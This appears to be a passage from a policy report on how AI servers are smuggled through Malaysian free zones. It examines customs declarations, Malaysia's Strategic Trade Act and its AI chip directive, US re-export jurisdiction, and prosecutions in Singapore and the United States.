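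It would be a poor tool for finding controlled hardware, however. The ranges are narrow because they target particular chips, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A server with a newer chip that has a TPP of 30,000 is above both ranges, so its importer would use code 9903.79.02, for goods that don't meet the parameters. The importer of an ordinary office server would use the same code.

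Revenue probably explains the choice of chips. BIS used the same two models as examples in the licensing policy for China that it introduced on the same day. That policy requires testing that forces chips made in Taiwan to enter the United States first, and importers can't reclaim the duty when the chips leave.

Other codes exempt chips for uses including large American data centres, research, start-ups and the public sector. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found the data-centre exemption still in place in late August, although a review that could end it was due on 1 July. For exempt goods, the additional code records how the importer intends to use the hardware, which an officer would have to take largely on trust.

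One useful effect of the American rule is that someone has to establish how powerful the chips are when they enter a US foreign-trade zone. Importers bringing in goods subject to the duty must give them "privileged foreign" status, which fixes their tariff classification on entry. There is no tax reason to make this check in the KLIA zone.

### Why a false description costs little

Customs administrations are good at catching false descriptions that reduce the tax owed. If an importer declares whisky as fruit juice, the treasury loses money, so auditors have a reason to compare the declaration with the invoice, the price and the bottles. They can also estimate how much revenue is lost to such fraud and assign staff accordingly.

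Declaring a server in a free zone as "electronic components" does not change the tax bill, which is zero under either description. The Customs Act also does not count goods genuinely in transit as imports for customs duty purposes. A revenue audit would therefore find nothing to recover.

A description such as "electronic components" may also be hard to prove false, since a server does consist of them. Many honest forwarders use equally vague wording, and an officer who treated it as suspicious every time would stop a lot of lawful freight, so it makes more sense to ask for the invoice than to accuse anyone.

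A false declaration still carries risks for the sender, but only if somebody discovers what was in the crates. The Customs Act sets penalties for incorrect declarations and falsified documents, and an insurer might refuse to pay for lost goods that the sender had misdescribed.

### Physical signs that contradict the paper

Officers can spot some contradictions before anyone opens a crate. The manifest gives the total weight and number of pieces, so an officer can work out the average weight per piece. At 150 kg each, the servers in the example are far too heavy to be single components. A crate of that weight could hold bare processors, but it would take a thousand or more of them, and their value would be very high. Computer cases or power supplies could also weigh that much, so weight can rule out some descriptions but can't prove what the goods are. Average weight is also less useful for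 a mixed load, as the 57 kg average on the master waybill showed.

Value is more revealing because the servers in the example cost about $2,700 per kilogram, far more than cases, cables or power supplies. The manifest doesn't normally include the price, so the officer has to obtain the invoice, which may be as false as the description. An accurate price next to a vague description is a strong warning sign, but a low price doesn't show whether the shipment contains servers.

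Scanning or opening the crate gives better evidence. A scan can show whether it holds one large machine or many small parts. If an officer opens the crate, the maker's label should give a model number, which the officer can look up to find the type and number of processors. This is the first point at which anyone can compare the goods with a control threshold. The comparison may need a specialist, because manufacturers sell similar-looking servers with different chips.

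Serial numbers can be more useful than model numbers because they identify individual machines rather than types. The manufacturer should be able to say which customer bought a machine, and investigators can trace later sales from there. But the manufacturer is usually in another country and may know only the first distributor. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that serial numbers are useful in data-centre inspections only if inspectors already have a reliable record of which chips should be there.

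Labels can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering and check that the equipment works. A customs officer in an airport warehouse can look for tampering, but may not have the power supply, cooling or expertise to switch on an AI server. The officer would probably have to send the serial number to the manufacturer and hold the crate until the company replied.

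## How Malaysian law applies inside a free zone

An officer needs a legal ground to hold a crate of servers in the KLIA zone. Tax law rarely provides one, because the owner owes no duty, so the ground has to come from the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's 2010 law on the export, transit, transhipment and brokering of sensitive goods. The Act applies inside free zones, but it is much less clear whether it covers AI servers on their way to an ordinary commercial buyer. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) and a Malaysian law firm have read it differently on this point.

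### The tax boundary and the national border

Section 2(1A) of the Customs Act 1967 places any zone the government has designated under the Free Zones Act 1990 outside the principal customs area, but keeps certain parts of the Customs Act in force there. For example, an airline landing at KLIA must still present its manifest. Parliament amended the Customs Act in 2019, 2020 and 2022, changing its treatment of goods in transit and giving senior customs officers police-type powers.

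The Strategic Trade Act defines exports by the national border. In the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text that went to Parliament, exporting means taking items "out of Malaysia", wherever in the country they start. MITI's *Circular on Movement of Strategic/Unlisted Items* (2012) applies this to free zones: moving goods between a zone and the principal customs area is not an export, because the goods stay in Malaysia. A server taken by lorry from a warehouse in Penang to the KLIA zone has left the customs area for tax purposes but is still in the country for export control.

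Customs forms K2 and K8 have a mandatory field for goods that fall under the Strategic Trade Act. Under the circular, companies must tick "NO" when goods are only entering or leaving a zone. That answer is correct even for a server that would need a permit to leave Malaysia. An officer searching the forms for controlled goods would miss that server unless the company made a second, accurate declaration when the server left Malaysia by air.

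Customs officers can enforce the Strategic Trade Act both inside and outside the principal customs area. Under the bill, they can search any premises, demand to see a permit and seize goods. If the Act conflicts with another law, the Act prevails.

Officers have not always used these powers fully. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 Frequently Asked Questions*, an official guide from 2015, says that customs could ask for a product's specifications but would "allow the export pending evaluation of the items". This is reasonable for a Malaysian factory that ships similar machines every week and will still be there if the evaluation goes against it, but it is a poor way to control a foreign-owned server, which could be out of reach before anyone had looked up the chip. The KLIA officers kept the servers they found in 2026, so they evidently do not follow this practice in every case.

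### Export, transit and transhipment

The Act covers three kinds of movement, which can overlap:

- **Export** is taking items out of Malaysia, or loading them onto an aircraft, ship or vehicle for that purpose.
- **Bringing in transit** is bringing items into Malaysia from another country when they are to leave again, on the same conveyance or a different one. It doesn't matter whether anyone unloads them. A foreign aircraft or ship that merely passes through Malaysia in accordance with international law is exempt.
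- **Transhipment** is unloading items and putting them on the same or another conveyance to leave Malaysia, under a through bill of lading, through air waybill or through manifest.

The lawful consignment from Taipei to Mumbai in the previous section involved both transit and export. The first leg was transit because the buyer had planned the onward flight from the start, and the second was an export because the servers left Malaysia. It was not transhipment because the 30 servers arrived and left under separate waybills. Breaking the journey in a zone therefore changes how the Act classifies the shipment, but the Act still applies.

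If the owner had sent the servers to the zone before finding a buyer, their departure would still be an export, but their arrival would be harder to call transit, because there might not yet have been a plan for them to leave Malaysia.

The label matters more when officers seize goods in a warehouse, as they did in October, because those goods have not left the country. Parliament made exports easier to prove in 2017 by adding section 12A (Conventus Law, 2017). The law now presumes an export once customs has cleared the goods to leave, or once someone has loaded them onto a conveyance that is about to depart. Servers in storage may have reached neither point. Transit fits them better because it is complete when the goods arrive, provided prosecutors can show a plan to send them on. The June paperwork, which reportedly listed Malaysia as a transit destination, would be useful evidence of that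 plan.

The 2010 bill required notice only for exports of goods not on Malaysia's control list. But in its 2015 guide and its directive on AI chips, the ministry also applies section 12 to transit and transhipment.

### Why the Act centres on weapons of mass destruction

Malaysia wrote the Strategic Trade Act with nuclear smuggling in mind. In the early 2000s, a factory near Kuala Lumpur made centrifuge parts for a buyer in Dubai who worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold nuclear technology to several governments. In October 2003, Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying some of them from Dubai to Libya. The manufacturer said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared it of wrongdoing.

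In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges states to control exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia passed the Act because of this resolution, according to MITI's guide. According to Conventus Law, the Act came into force on 1 January 2011 and made Malaysia the second country in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to adopt such controls, after Singapore.

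The Khan case resembles the alleged AI chip smuggling in that each involves a commercial intermediary, a stop in a trading hub and local companies that may not know what their customer is doing. But Libya wanted the centrifuge parts for a weapons programme, while a smuggled AI server may be going to a company that wants to train a chatbot. The United States might still prohibit that sale, because its chip controls apply to whole countries.

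The Act's main concept is the "restricted activity", which is any activity that supports the development, production, use, storage or spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. It also covers taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities. Selling servers to a missile manufacturer could therefore qualify even if the manufacturer used them only for its payroll, but selling them to a commercial cloud company with no link to weapons would not.

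Section 9 requires a permit for every export, transit or transhipment of an item on the Strategic Items List, whether or not a restricted activity is proved. Unlisted goods fall under the catch-all control in section 12, which depends on a restricted activity. MITI chose section 12 for AI chips.

### What Directive No. 1/2025 covers

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) took effect on 14 July 2025. The Controller is the official who administers the Act. The directive sets its thresholds in the same units as the American rules, and its main categories, 3U090 for chips and 4U090 for computers that contain them, closely resemble the American codes 3A090 and 4A090. It therefore covers complete servers as well as loose chips.

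A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more always meets the threshold. The example chip in the first section has a TPP of 16,000, more than three times that figure. Less powerful data-centre chips, with a TPP of at least 1,600, may also qualify if their performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres.

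Whether the directive covers a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 depends on the chip's area. At 300 square millimetres, its density is about 6.7 and the directive covers it. At 500 square millimetres the density is 4, which is still enough. At 800 it is 2.5, and the directive doesn't cover the chip. An officer can't get these numbers from a manifest, and may not find the chip's area in a sales brochure either.

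Although MITI announced the rule as a control on chips of US origin, the directive applies to any chip that meets the thresholds, as Rahmat Lim & Partners point out. Officials therefore do not have to establish where a seized chip was designed or made.

Anyone who has to notify MITI must do so at least 30 days before moving the goods. The ministry then decides whether the movement may go ahead and whether it needs a permit. Its assessment form asks for the chip model, quantity, end user, intended use, route and final destination, along with a waybill number if there is one. The airline's manifest lacks much of this, so a truthful form would close most of the information gap described in the previous section.

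The 30-day notice period is awkward for honest traders. The servers bound for Mumbai spent three weeks in the zone, so even if the 30 days ran only to their departure, the forwarder would have had to notify MITI nine days before they arrived. An owner who found a buyer after the servers arrived would have to store them for at least another month, so a long stay in the zone can be a sign of compliance.

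Holders of single-use permits must also submit a delivery verification statement within two months of export, according to MITI's announcements page, *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. Under the 2015 guide, proof of delivery must come from the recipient, the end user or the courier, and a customs form does not count. This is better evidence than the export declaration that a tax auditor accepts, but officials get it only from companies that applied for a permit.

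### Does every shipment of AI chips need a permit?

MITI announced in July 2025 that "all" exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin were subject to a permit. But the announcement's next sentence described section 12 as applying when a person knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that an item will be misused or used for a restricted activity. The directive itself mentions only restricted activities.

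A month later, Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded from a plain reading of the directive and section 12(1) that a shipper does not have to notify anyone unless it knows of, or has grounds to suspect, a link to weapons of mass destruction. The firm added that it was not yet clear whether MITI would demand notice in every case.

MITI does seem to expect it. Its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells companies to submit the assessment form if their product meets the thresholds or if they can't tell whether it does. The guideline sets no condition about knowledge and confirms that the directive applies in free industrial and free commercial zones.

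| | Who must notify MITI? | Who needs a permit? |
|---|---|---|
| MITI's announcement | A person who knows or has grounds to suspect misuse or a restricted activity | Everyone moving high-performance AI chips of US origin |
| The directive | A person who knows or has grounds to suspect a restricted activity | "Any person" moving "such" chips, once officials have decided whether to allow it |
| MITI's guideline | Everyone whose product meets the thresholds or might do so | Those whom MITI tells to apply |
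| Rahmat Lim & Partners | A person who knows or has grounds to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction | Those who had to notify and received approval |

The wording of the directive supports the lawyers' reading. MITI used almost the same formula for ball bearings in December 2024, identifying them by four tariff codes and requiring 30 days' notice if the exporter knew of or had grounds to suspect a restricted activity. Ball bearings are used in ordinary products such as washing machines and bicycles, so the ministry can hardly have wanted notice of every shipment, and the condition about knowledge or suspicion must have limited the duty. The same words should limit the duty for AI chips in the same way.

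The structure of the Act supports the same conclusion. Under section 7, the minister adds goods to the Strategic Items List by an order in the official gazette, and everyone then needs a permit to export them. If the Controller could impose the same universal requirement by directive, there would be little need for a gazette order. The directive relies on powers that, in the bill, cover administering the Act, issuing directives on export screening and doing whatever is incidental to those tasks, but not adding goods to the list.

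In the bill, section 12 also applies when the authority informs a person that an unlisted item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity, and MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a set of official slides, still lists this as a separate trigger. The ministry could argue that the directive informed the whole industry that advanced AI chips may be used this way, so every shipper now has a duty to notify. This would be the strongest legal basis for its position, but the directive doesn't invoke it and lists only knowledge and reasonable suspicion as conditions. MITI's 2015 guide also describes the trigger more narrowly, as a notice that the items "are intended or are likely to be used" for a restricted activity, which sounds like a warning about a particular transaction.

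The lawyers' reading of the text seems better, although no Malaysian court appears to have ruled on it. Most companies will follow the guideline anyway, because filling in a form is easier than testing that reading in a criminal trial.

The dispute matters most in cases like the two at KLIA. Suppose prosecutors prove that a forwarder knew 30 crates contained AI servers, called them "electronic components" and planned to send them to a prohibited buyer. On MITI's reading, the failure to notify is enough for an offence under section 12. On the lawyers' reading, prosecutors also have to connect the shipment with weapons of mass destruction. The false description suggests that the forwarder had something to hide, but that could have been a breach of American law. (The description might still be an offence under the Customs Act.)

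Suspicious circumstances could help prosecutors make the connection. MITI's guideline lists warning signs, including shell companies as buyers, large transactions with new or unknown firms, and goods sent to a free zone "with unclear onward destinations". A forwarder who ignored several of them might have had reasonable grounds to suspect diversion. A court would still have to decide whether suspecting diversion amounts to suspecting a restricted activity, and that inference would be hard to justify if the buyer had no known military ties.

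### Penalties for knowing and unknowing breaches

The maximum penalties under section 12 depend on the offender's state of mind. They are as follows for goods other than arms:

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Fine of RM20 million |
| Unintentional or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | Fine of RM10 million |

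The lower tier might seem to settle the argument in MITI's favour. If people can break section 12 without knowledge, the duty to notify would seem not to depend on what they know.

The bill suggests an answer, because the two provisions concern different kinds of knowledge. The duty to notify depends on what the shipper knows or ought to suspect about the use of the goods. The penalty depends on whether the shipper intended to move them unlawfully without a permit, or knew that doing so was unlawful. A forwarder who suspected that a customer works on missiles, but did not know that Malaysia requires a permit, would have to give notice and would fall into the lower tier for failing to do so. The same might be true of a forwarder who had good reason to be suspicious but never thought about it. The lower tier therefore makes sense on the lawyers' reading too.

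These figures were minimum penalties until an amendment made them maximums on 8 September 2017, according to *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* (Yusof, 2017), a presentation by the Controller of the time. A judge can now impose a small fine on a careless first offender. The change also limits the deterrent for companies. The maximum corporate fine of RM20 million is about two-fifths of the customs value of either KLIA consignment, so losing the servers could cost the owner more than the fine.

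The 2017 amendment also allowed out-of-court settlements. For offences specified in regulations, an officer with the public prosecutor's written consent can offer to drop a case in return for a payment of up to half the maximum fine. The government issued such regulations in 2022. If they cover section 12, a company could settle even a knowing breach for RM10 million or less without a judge having to decide what the section means.

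The 2017 amendment exempted freight forwarders that only provide transport from registering as brokers, but they can still be responsible for an export or transit. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) includes an invitation to a workshop for logistics firms, which states that the AI chip directive "introduces a legal liability for Malaysian freight forwarders". Under the 2015 guide, a warehouse keeper who stores goods for a foreign owner should find out whether they are strategic by getting the classification from the manufacturer or owner, but a dishonest owner would supply a false one. The guide notes that the Act applies abroad and that Malaysia can use it against such an owner. In practice, officials would first have to identify the owner and obtain custody or another government's help.

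### Has Malaysia put AI chips on its control list?

Adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List would end the dispute over the shipper's knowledge, because listed items need a permit regardless of what the shipper knows or suspects. MITI said in July 2025 that it was considering adding them and described the directive as a way to close gaps in the meantime.

More than a year later, the interim measure was still in place. Malaysia notified it to the World Trade Organization on 17 July 2026, and the WTO (2026) database lists it as "non-automatic licensing" for the export of "unlisted strategic goods". Non-automatic licensing means that officials can refuse an application. The term fits MITI's view that AI chips need permission as a class, but the word "unlisted" confirms that section 12 is still the legal basis for requiring it. A notification to the WTO also can't change the wording of a criminal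 offence.

MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to June 2025, a month before the directive. The ministry revised the directive in December 2025, and companies with an approved internal compliance programme can now apply for permits that cover several shipments. The ministry kept the condition about knowledge, which Rahmat Lim & Partners had drawn attention to four months earlier.

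Some AI servers may already be on the list under older entries. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* advises exporters to check this, because a listed chip needs a permit whether or not the directive covers it. Several of the directive's categories cover goods that appear in the list's entries for electronics, computers and encryption and also meet the new performance thresholds. The directive calls these goods unlisted, even though the Act defines unlisted items as those not on the list. Prosecutors could perhaps rely on section 9 for a server that meets one of the older entries, and so avoid the argument about weapons. They would need the server's model and full specifications to know whether it meets one, and customs has not published either for the KLIA servers.

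Listing could also create a new problem in free zones. Under the 2015 guide, listed items in transit or transhipment need no permit if they stay in a free zone for less than 30 days. The exemption excludes certain sensitive items and destinations with restricted end users. It suits routine cargo that changes planes, but smuggled servers might also spend less than 30 days at KLIA. MITI's guideline on AI chips mentions no such exemption. If the government lists the chips without excluding them from the exemption, moving them through a free zone on a short stay could in some cases become easier than it is now. The government amended the regulations in 2025, so the exemption may have changed since the guide appeared.

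The 2017 reforms also relaxed the requirement for an end-use statement, in which the recipient declares what the goods are for. According to Yusof's presentation, applicants could instead send documents such as an invoice, waybill or packing list if the goods were in transit or transhipment and did not belong to the applicant. A typical forwarder in an airport zone meets these conditions. The concession did not extend to 13 restricted countries. Accepting other documents is understandable, since a forwarder may have no contact with the final user, but it weakens the evidence in the cases where the final user is hardest to identify.

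MITI has proposed to reverse this as part of a wider reform of the Act. Baker McKenzie's summary of the proposals, *Malaysia*, lists 33 amendments and five new provisions, which the ministry hoped to bring into force on 1 January 2026. End-use statements or similar documents would be mandatory. Officials could add items to the control list by notification instead of a gazetted order, which would suit fast-changing products such as AI chips. Civil aviation and port authority officers would gain enforcement powers, and all authorised officers would have stronger powers to examine documents and digital data when checking whether goods are controlled.

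By November 2025, the ministry was saying only that the start date would be in 2026. Its announcements up to October 2026 mention neither an amended Act nor the listing of AI chips.

### Malaysia's position on American controls

Malaysian ministers have long said the country recognises sanctions only if the UN Security Council imposes them. MITI took a softer line on chips in July 2025. It said Malaysia supports trade in line with "multilaterally agreed commitments", but that companies should comply with the international obligations that apply to them, to avoid secondary sanctions. These are penalties a country imposes on foreign firms for dealing with its targets. The government did not promise to enforce American law, but it warned companies not to expect protection from American penalties.

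In practice the permit system gives American decisions considerable weight. The directive requires an application to include a re-export licence from the country of origin, although the form's checklist asks for an American one only "if applicable". MITI's 2015 guide, which predates the chip controls, already allowed officials to refuse a permit if the exporting country regulated the goods and had not approved the transaction. If the United States refuses a licence, Malaysia can refuse its own permit without formally recognising the American rule. The two governments also cooperate on training, and the US State Department helped to run the October 2025 workshop for freight forwarders, which had 40 places.

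Later that month, Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement that included terms on export controls. The current status of those terms is unclear, but the chip permit does not depend on them. MITI introduced the permit three months before the agreement, and Malaysia's 2026 notification to the WTO justifies it by citing Resolution 1540 and the security exceptions in trade law. Citing the resolution lets Malaysia present the permit as a multilateral commitment, but it also ties the permit more closely to weapons of mass destruction, and that link is the source of the legal weakness.

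American pressure increased in November 2026 with the new licence requirement, which The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reported on 17 November. Banking executives cited in Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) said lenders had already halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres before the announcement. Because Malaysia wants more data centres, it has a strong interest in persuading Washington that its airports are not a route around US export controls.

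The government chose to cooperate. On 18 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data-centre operators should comply with the new rules (AsiaOne). He was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and their effect on data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day, a deputy minister told Parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

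Johari had also said that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could help officials check whether servers that entered Malaysia for local use are still there. It would do little about servers that stay in their crates at KLIA and leave on another flight. Malaysia would still depend on the Strategic Trade Act for those.

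## Re-export law and the court cases in the United States and Singapore

Flying the same crates onward may also break American law, however a Malaysian court interprets section 12. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover goods as well as places and people. A server remains subject to them after it leaves the United States, and can be subject to them even if it was never there.

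### Jurisdiction over goods abroad

US export regulations can cover a server because it is of American origin, or because it was made abroad with more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% by value. Most AI servers built in Asia are covered instead by the foreign direct product rule. The regulations still apply after a server is resold, so if the first owner of a server in Jakarta needed a licence to send it to Shanghai, the fourth generally needs one too.

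The regulations also cover some sales in which nothing crosses a border. BIS calls a change of user or use within one foreign country an in-country transfer, and such a transfer can require a licence. Suppose one trader in the KLIA zone sells a server to another, and the server stays on the same shelf. Malaysian customs has nothing to tax, but the sale could still violate American law if the buyer's parent company is in China.

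BIS goes by an export's intended destination, so a server meant from the start for Shenzhen is a shipment to China even if it spends three weeks in a free zone at KLIA. BIS also lists some countries, mostly former Soviet states, through which certain goods may not even pass without authorisation. Malaysia and Singapore are not among them. Free zones are not exempt, because the regulations expressly cover goods in foreign-trade zones inside the United States and a zone abroad is part of its host country.

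Other governments have long disputed that jurisdiction can rest on where a product or its technology came from. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made by American subsidiaries or with American technology. A court in The Hague ordered one such subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, to deliver its goods anyway, and Washington withdrew the measures that November. Today Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it expects companies there to take such controls into account.

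The American claim can still be expensive for a foreign firm. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate and its Singapore affiliate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying foreign-made drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. Unlike Seagate, which had a large American business to protect, a small trading company in an Asian free zone may have none. The main American weapon against such a company is to cut it off from suppliers. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did this to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on 23 November 2026.

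### What a forwarder is expected to know

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $12 million consignment like the one in the earlier example, the maximum would be $24 million, roughly five times the largest fine a company can face under section 12 of Malaysia's Act. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

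Knowledge matters most for companies that only handle the goods. The regulations forbid anyone to store, transport, forward or finance an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, which BIS can infer when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A warehouse keeper in Sepang who works out where the crates are going and stores them anyway could therefore be liable without owning, selling or moving the servers.

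Malaysia's section 12 requires only reasonable grounds for suspicion, but as the lawyers read it, the suspicion must concern weapons of mass destruction. The American test covers any violation of the regulations but requires something closer to certainty. A forwarder in a free zone who is nearly sure that 30 servers are bound for an ordinary software company in Shenzhen would have a serious problem under the American test and perhaps none under section 12.

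BIS publishes a list of red flags that oblige a company to ask questions before it goes ahead with a transaction. They include an abnormal shipping route, a customer who is evasive about how it will use the product, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The last is less useful for screening zone traffic, because lawful waybills often name a forwarder as consignee. It is more useful to the manufacturer, whose invoice should name a real buyer. If the only customer named is a forwarder, the manufacturer has good reason to stop and ask who wants the servers.

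### What American officials can see

Before a controlled server leaves an American airport, the exporter must file an electronic record. It names the exporter, the ultimate consignee and any intermediate consignee, and gives the country of destination, the value, the export-control classification and the licence or exception that the exporter relies on. A truthful record connects the forwarder in the free-trade zone with the final buyer, which the airline's manifest at KLIA does not, and even a false record gives investigators a name and address to check.

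Flying a server from Taiwan to Malaysia creates no such record. US rules may require the companies involved to keep records for five years, but they normally send them to BIS only if they apply for a licence or BIS asks. BIS can't ask about a shipment it doesn't know about, and other governments hold the customs declarations that might reveal it.

American officers also cannot search a foreign free zone on American authority. BIS sends officers abroad to carry out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. These checks require the host government's consent and usually the company's cooperation. When BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described the check as voluntary. Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through this check, although its own police had been investigating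 the company for four months.

BIS is small for its job, with fewer than 600 staff in recent years to cover every controlled product and every country. Congress raised its funding from about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Before that increase, it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, including one in Singapore who covered most of Southeast Asia. At two checks a week, one officer would complete about a hundred a year across the region, for machine tools and aircraft parts as well as servers. The extra money should pay for more officers, but they would still need permission to enter a warehouse at KLIA.

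### Singapore's US$390 million case

Singapore's investigation began in February 2025 with an anonymous tip. The home affairs minister says in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) that the tip did not come from any government. Officers carried out raids on 26 February, and the next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming with fraud.

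The value comes from a hearing two weeks later, when prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer responded that he wanted proof of the value of his client's alleged transactions. The figure covers the deals under investigation, and nobody has shown that servers worth that much reached China.

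The servers allegedly went from American suppliers to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that his officials did not know whether Malaysia was the final stop, because they had "no visibility beyond our borders". He had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. Twenty months later, the police were still trying to find out whether servers in the wider investigation had gone on from Malaysia.

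Prosecutors avoided that problem by charging the men with lying to the sellers. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a company in the Aperia group would be the end user of the servers. Wei, Woon and a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, were key officers of the Aperia companies. Li allegedly told Super Micro that its servers would stay with another company, Luxuriate Your Life, which would lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a criminal violation of American export law.

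Charging buyers with deceiving their suppliers has advantages for a transit country. Prosecutors need to prove only that the buyer made a false statement to the supplier, not that a chip met an American threshold or that a crate reached Shanghai. But the offence would be much harder to prove if the supplier never asked about the end user, or if its managers knew the answer was false.

The case now also includes money laundering charges. Police have restrained a house worth about S$55 million (around US$43 million) that they say Wei bought partly with criminal proceeds. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies linked to him allegedly acquired from Aperia International. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) puts the total charged at five people and six companies. In the California case described below, prosecutors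 allege a price of about US$281,000 a server. At that price, 917 servers would be worth some US$258 million, or about two-thirds of the US$390 million, though the server models may have been quite different.

The case has not reached a verdict. Singapore Law Watch reported that pre-trial conferences for Wei and three companies would take place on 14 August 2026.

Neither the police statement nor the minister mentioned a free zone. The closest official wording is in the ministry's November 2026 statement on the wider investigation, which describes servers "exported through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market". That description fits both goods held in a Singapore free zone and goods in ordinary transit, so it does not establish that anyone used a zone.

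The ministry also complains that it has received limited information or assistance from the United States. Singapore asked US officials in July 2025 to secure Super Micro's cooperation and repeated the request several times from September. Washington needs Singapore's help to find out what happened to servers after they left the United States, while Singapore needs American records to prove what the buyers said. The two governments have agreed to keep communicating about their investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026), and are working on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

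### The August 2025 California case

In August 2025 federal agents in California arrested two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, on a criminal complaint alleging that they violated the Export Control Reform Act. Their company, ALX Solutions, operated from El Monte, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors alleged that between October 2022 and July 2025 it sent advanced Nvidia chips, worth tens of millions of dollars, and other technology to China without licences.

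The Justice Department said that ALX had made at least 20 shipments to freight-forwarding and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of them appeared to have paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including a $1 million payment in January 2024. A freight company that receives valuable chips without paying for them is probably handling them for someone else, and the bank records suggested that this might be the companies that paid ALX.

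One invoice from 2023, for more than $28 million, listed a customer in Singapore. According to press accounts of the complaint, the American export control officer there could not confirm that the goods had arrived and did not find the company at the address given. Officers are supposed to check the recipients that sellers or exporters name, as this one did, but the alleged shipments continued until July 2025.

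The published allegations describe forwarders in the two countries but no free zone. After the arrests, a judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond. A complaint comes early in an American prosecution, and its allegations are unproven.

### The indictment of people linked to Super Micro

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and the broker Ting-Wei Sun. A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, managed Super Micro's Taiwan office and was a fugitive at the time. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States and defraud the government. Fortune (2026) notes that the indictment did not name the company.

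The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use. Workers assembled many of them in the United States, and the manufacturer sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics company repackaged them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Malaysia allows repackaging as an ordinary activity in free commercial zones, but the department does not say where this repackaging took place and does not name a free zone, Malaysia or Singapore.

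Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that "massive quantities" went to China. They give a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States allegedly went to China. That is more than twice BIS's annual budget. News reports often call this a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, which overstates the allegation.

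Prosecutors say the conspirators used the replica servers in two inspections, one by the manufacturer's auditors and one by the Commerce Department. An end-use check gives little assurance if it only confirms that equipment of the right kind is in the warehouse.

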